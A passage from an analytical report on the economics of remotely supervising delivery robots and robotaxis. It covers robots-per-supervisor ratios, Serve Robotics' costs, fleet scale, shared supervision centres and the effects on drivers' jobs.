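Raising the ratio above ten robots per person opens fewer new uses, since doubling it to 20 lowers the cost by only 75 cents. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives a long-term target of about $1 per delivery. On the assumptions above, reaching that target would take 67 robots per person at $30 an hour, or 17 at $7.50.

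A company can also earn more from each trip by selling advertising, which made up nearly half of Serve's food-delivery revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If advertising added $3 per trip to the $3 fee, a company could roughly break even with three robots per person.

A higher ratio can also cost money through late or failed deliveries. Zach Rash, Coco's chief executive, wants operators to handle ten robots each, but only if one stalled robot does not delay the rest. Singer illustrates the risk with a company that earns $1 on each of 100 orders worth $50 apiece, so that two refunds wipe out the profit. In the example above, going from seven robots per person to ten saves 64 cents a delivery, so one extra $50 refund in every 78 deliveries would cancel the saving.

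Serve's accounts suggest that real costs are far above those in the table. Its cost of revenues was $12.0 million in the second quarter, and its robots were available for a combined 9,809 hours a day, or about $13.50 per robot-hour. Revenue was about $3.60 per robot-hour. These figures include hospital robots and software sales, and BTW Media points out that Serve has not published how often its delivery robots need remote help. At $30 an hour per supervisor, supervision could account for $10 of the $13.50 if each person covered three robots, or $3 if each covered ten. With ten robots per person, Serve would lose money even if supervision were free.

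Lower costs do not guarantee more orders either, because a robot company's volume can depend heavily on a few delivery platforms. In August, Serve cut its revenue forecast for the year to between $9 million and $10 million because it received fewer orders than expected through Uber Eats. It raised the forecast to $12 million in November, after work for DoorDash and Grubhub had tripled its daily deliveries, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

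The platforms may also keep the savings. Starship says its robots already cost $3 to $4 less per delivery than a human courier, and cites a Barclays estimate that such savings could add about $16 billion a year to the platforms' profits. Savings kept as profit do not lower prices, so they do not attract the low-value orders that a cheaper service would.

### Supervisors or better software

Making machines need less help costs money once and saves wages every year:

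yearly saving = machine-hours per year × w × (1/N before − 1/N after)

Serve's robots were available for about 3.6 million hours a year at the second-quarter rate. The table uses illustrative ratios and assumes that each increase in the ratio costs $20 million in engineering, about what Serve spent on research and development in that quarter.

| Robots per person | Saving at $30 an hour | Time to recover $20 million | Saving at $7.50 an hour | Time to recover $20 million |
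|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 10 | $25.1 million a year | 10 months | $6.3 million a year | 3 years |
| From 10 to 20 | $5.4 million | 4 years | $1.3 million | 15 years |
| From 20 to 40 | $2.7 million | 7 years | $0.7 million | 30 years |

If supervisors cost $30 an hour, a company would readily pay to go from three robots per supervisor to ten, and might pay to reach 20. At $7.50 an hour, it would probably stop at ten. A company with three robots per supervisor could save $27 million a year, without any engineering, by moving the work to a country where supervisors cost $7.50 an hour. After that move, software that raised the ratio to ten would save only $6 million a year, instead of the $25 million it would have saved before.

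A legal cap on the number of robots per supervisor can weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to improve its software. A fixed cap eliminates the wage saving from better software. But if companies can exceed a cap of three once their robots prove reliable, software good enough for ten robots per person is worth the full $25 million a year, and software that needs no supervisor is worth $36 million. A regulator who wants companies to improve their machines should therefore let the permitted ratio rise as the machines prove reliable.

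Serve's development spending makes sense only if the company expects a much larger fleet or gains beyond cheaper supervision. At its second-quarter rate, Serve spends $81 million a year on research and development, while supervising its whole fleet at three robots per person and $30 an hour would cost $36 million. Faster delivery is one other gain. Serve reported in November that its robots had become 13% faster, which saves up to three and a half minutes on a half-hour delivery. That reduces the cost of supervision by up to 58 cents at three robots per person, but only 17 cents at ten.

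Paying one person to watch each robot can also be cheaper than leaving it unsupervised while its software is still poor. *CostNav* tested seven navigation programs on a simulated delivery robot, and all of them lost money. The program that completed the most deliveries, CANVAS, delivered food on time and intact in 70% of runs but lost $28.40 a run, including an estimated $14.38 for injuries to pedestrians. The study's operating costs exclude remote operators. The average run lasted 103 seconds, so a person watching one robot throughout would cost 86 cents at $30 an hour and would pay for themselves by preventing 6% of the injury costs. The injury estimates are rough because they come from car-crash data adjusted for the robot's weight, but they could be far too high and supervision could still save money.

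Companies make the same comparison for work at the depot. An interviewee in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) said an inexpensive kit could let vehicles drive themselves to the charger or through the car wash. The researchers note that a company would have to weigh the cost of such a system against paying a person to do the work. A participant in *Navigating the Last Mile* said companies fit as few sensors as possible to commercial robots and won't add any just for remote driving. That favours requests a person can answer with a simple command, which also lets each operator supervise more robots.

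### How large a fleet must be

Staffing one supervisor's seat day and night at $30 an hour costs about $263,000 a year, whether the seat covers ten machines or a thousand. Like France's minimum crew, this fixed cost favours larger fleets, but software development is a much bigger one. The table shows both costs per machine for fleets of different sizes, using Serve's software development spending of $81 million a year.

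| Machines in the fleet | One seat, per machine and year | Software development, per machine and year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $26,300 | $8.1 million |
| 100 | $2,630 | $811,000 |
| 1,000 | $263 | $81,100 |
| 10,000 | $26 | $8,110 |

A robotaxi costs about $89,000 a year to run at BCG's forecast of $1.29 a mile and Waymo's mileage, so the cost of a supervision seat falls below 1% of a company's costs once it has about 300 cars. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of around 35,000 US robotaxis in 2030, enough for more than 100 companies of that size. This fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that firms reach economies of scale fairly quickly. If only a few companies survive, the cost of developing software will be a more likely reason than the cost of supervision.

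Small companies can also share supervisors. Suppose ten companies each have 30 machines, and each machine makes one two-minute request an hour. Under the square-root rule, each company needs two people on duty, for a total of 20. A shared centre for all 300 machines needs 14, which saves about $1.6 million a year. Ten companies with 3,000 machines each would cut their staff by only 6% by sharing, so large companies have little reason to take part.

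The gain for small companies depends on agents being able to handle ten kinds of robot. If unfamiliar controls make each request take 60% longer, the shared centre needs 20 people and saves nothing. The centre therefore has to give its agents a common screen and set of commands, which may be harder to arrange than the staffing.

Some firms already sell parts of such a service. *Navigating the Last Mile* names DriveU and Ottopia among companies that offer delivery firms software for remote operation and fleet management. Plus One Robotics supervises robots at several customers' sites, though it sells the robots too. Serve has started to license its technology to other robot makers, beginning with Bedrock Robotics. These examples do not show that competitors are willing to share the same agents, and competitors have a reason not to, because the agents' answers are training data.

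Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston expected companies to outsource only some of the work. Ride-hailing apps already use security firms to help passengers by phone or chat, and robotaxi companies could do the same. The researchers thought advice to the car would be harder to outsource, for technical and regulatory reasons. Waymo has gone further than they expected, because outside vendors employ its agents in the Philippines. But those agents assist only Waymo's cars, so Waymo gets cheaper labour without sharing a pool of agents with other companies.

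Cheaper supervision will not necessarily push human drivers out of the market. Truslow and Higgins, of the Eno Center for Transportation, argue that robotaxis and human drivers will work side by side for a long time. A robotaxi company pays for its cars even when they sit idle, so it will not buy enough to meet the evening peak. Human drivers bring their own cars and come out when fares rise. Suppose a robotaxi costs $20,000 a year in depreciation, software and depot work, and the company needs it for only 300 peak hours a year. That is $67 an hour before any supervision. Cutting supervision from $3 an hour to 75 cents would lower the total only from about $70 an hour to $67.

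The two researchers compare this with cash machines and self-service checkouts, which took over simple transactions while bank tellers and cashiers kept the complex ones and helped at busy times. Lyft, which sells rides with human drivers, funded their research, though the Eno Center kept editorial control. The argument about peak hours doesn't depend on who funded it, but it weakens if cars get cheaper or can be used for other work between peaks, such as deliveries.

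### Fewer jobs, differently combined

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, assuming that the work simply moves from taxis to robotaxis. Their 2023 paper puts the number of US taxi and ride-hailing jobs at more than 830,000. If all of that work shifted to robotaxis, about 470,000 to 630,000 jobs would be lost. Judging by Truslow and Higgins's argument, a complete shift seems unlikely.

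Cheaper rides would also bring new passengers, and the extra trips would need staff. To keep the number of jobs unchanged, trips would have to grow 2.3-fold if robotaxis cut jobs per trip by 57%, and 4.2-fold if they cut them by 76%. If fares halved, that growth would require a demand elasticity of 1.2 to 2.1, meaning that each 1% cut in the fare would have to increase trips by 1.2% to 2.1%. Even then, the new jobs would not necessarily go to the people who lost theirs.

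The same study found that the distribution of wages would shift higher. But even if the remaining workers earned 25% more, the premium the French ministry assumes for remote operators, total pay would fall by 46% to 70%.

Justin Kintz, Waymo's global head of public policy, told Fortune that the company's growth brings "new, non-college and trades-work roles" to communities around the United States. He may well be right about the kind of work, since cars need mechanics, electricians and cleaners near where they drive. The remote jobs are easier to move abroad. His claim doesn't conflict with the estimate by Kaplan and colleagues, because he did not say how many drivers' jobs the new roles would replace.

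In their 2023 paper, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston listed who does each task in a taxi service with and without a driver:

| Task | Ride-hailing or taxi service | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Cleaning, charging or refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Remote assistant and app |
| Help after a crash or breakdown | Driver | Field support agent |
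| Watching the vehicle and advising it | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, who also maintains the sensors |

An interview study found no full replacement for the help drivers give passengers, such as assisting someone with a disability. One interviewee said very little technology "actually substitutes for the people helping people part". A service that removes the driver may therefore lower its costs partly by doing less for some riders.

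Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, identified three ways companies regroup such tasks, which they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The table seems to contain examples of the first two. The driver's work is now spread over three jobs, and the remote assistant combines customer service, safety reminders and advice to the car. Counting only lost driving jobs therefore misses changes to the rest of the service.

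Taxi and ride-hailing drivers may find it hard to move into the new jobs. Many field support agents were once safety drivers, but that route closes as companies stop using them. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers are often immigrants and members of racial minorities who could not find full-time wage work, and the researchers asked whether they could realistically move into the industry.

### Experts and exceptions

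In 2000, Luis Garicano introduced a theory of organisations in which a few people handle the problems others cannot. Ide and Talamàs (2023) extended it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who take on routine problems, while more knowledgeable people become solvers, who deal only with the exceptions. The solvers' time limits how many workers they can support.

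The arithmetic is the same as for fan-out. If workers can solve a share z of their problems alone, and helping with one of the others takes a solver a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, then:

workers per solver = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If workers solve 90% of problems and h is a fifth, one solver can support 50 workers. If they learn to solve 95%, the solver can support 100. Some delivery-robot centres have a similar hierarchy. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described observers who only watch the robots, operators above them who can act, and a shift manager. In other centres, one person does all of this for about seven robots.

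Ide and Talamàs model AI as software that any company can run in as many copies as its computing power allows, all with the same knowledge. The effects depend on how much the AI knows and on whether it may work by itself:

| Type of AI | What happens to the organisation | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a worker | The best solvers turn to supporting AI, and some workers become solvers | The most knowledgeable gain, the least knowledgeable lose |
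| Works alone, knows as much as a solver | The least knowledgeable ask AI for help, and some solvers go back to routine work | The most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| May only advise people | People keep the routine work | The least knowledgeable gain most, but total output is lower than with AI that works alone |

A robotaxi most resembles the first type, because it takes over routine driving and calls a person for the exceptions. The theory then predicts that drivers lose and the people who handle exceptions gain. This agrees with the model by Kaplan and colleagues, which predicts fewer jobs at higher average pay. But Ide and Talamàs wrote about office work such as drafting contracts, and excluded machines that do physical work.

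The comparison also fails because solvers in the theory know more than workers. A remote agent who sees that a traffic light is dark, or that a car is empty, is using no knowledge that a taxi driver lacks. The car needs the agent because it fails at some things that most people find easy. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows for this by giving people and AI two kinds of knowledge, so neither has to be better overall. Suppose problems vary evenly and independently in difficulty on two scales, one for each kind of knowledge, and solving a problem requires enough of both. A car that can handle 95% of the range on one scale and 60% on the other solves 57% of problems alone. A person who can handle 70% and 90% solves 63%. If the car can supply the first kind of knowledge and the person the second, they solve 86% together.

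Supervisors can earn little even when the machines depend on them, if many other people could do the job. Waymo's split between routine agents and a senior incident team fits this. The higher pay that the theory predicts for solvers is therefore more likely to go to the incident team, or to engineers who check the work of software agents, than to human agents who answer routine requests.

Ide and Talamàs conclude that limiting AI's autonomy reduces inequality but also reduces output. Capping the number of machines per supervisor has a similar effect. At Waymo's size in February 2026, a cap of three cars in service per supervisor on duty would have added about 460 seats staffed around the clock, or roughly 2,000 jobs at four and a half people per seat. At $30 an hour, those seats would have cost about $120 million a year.
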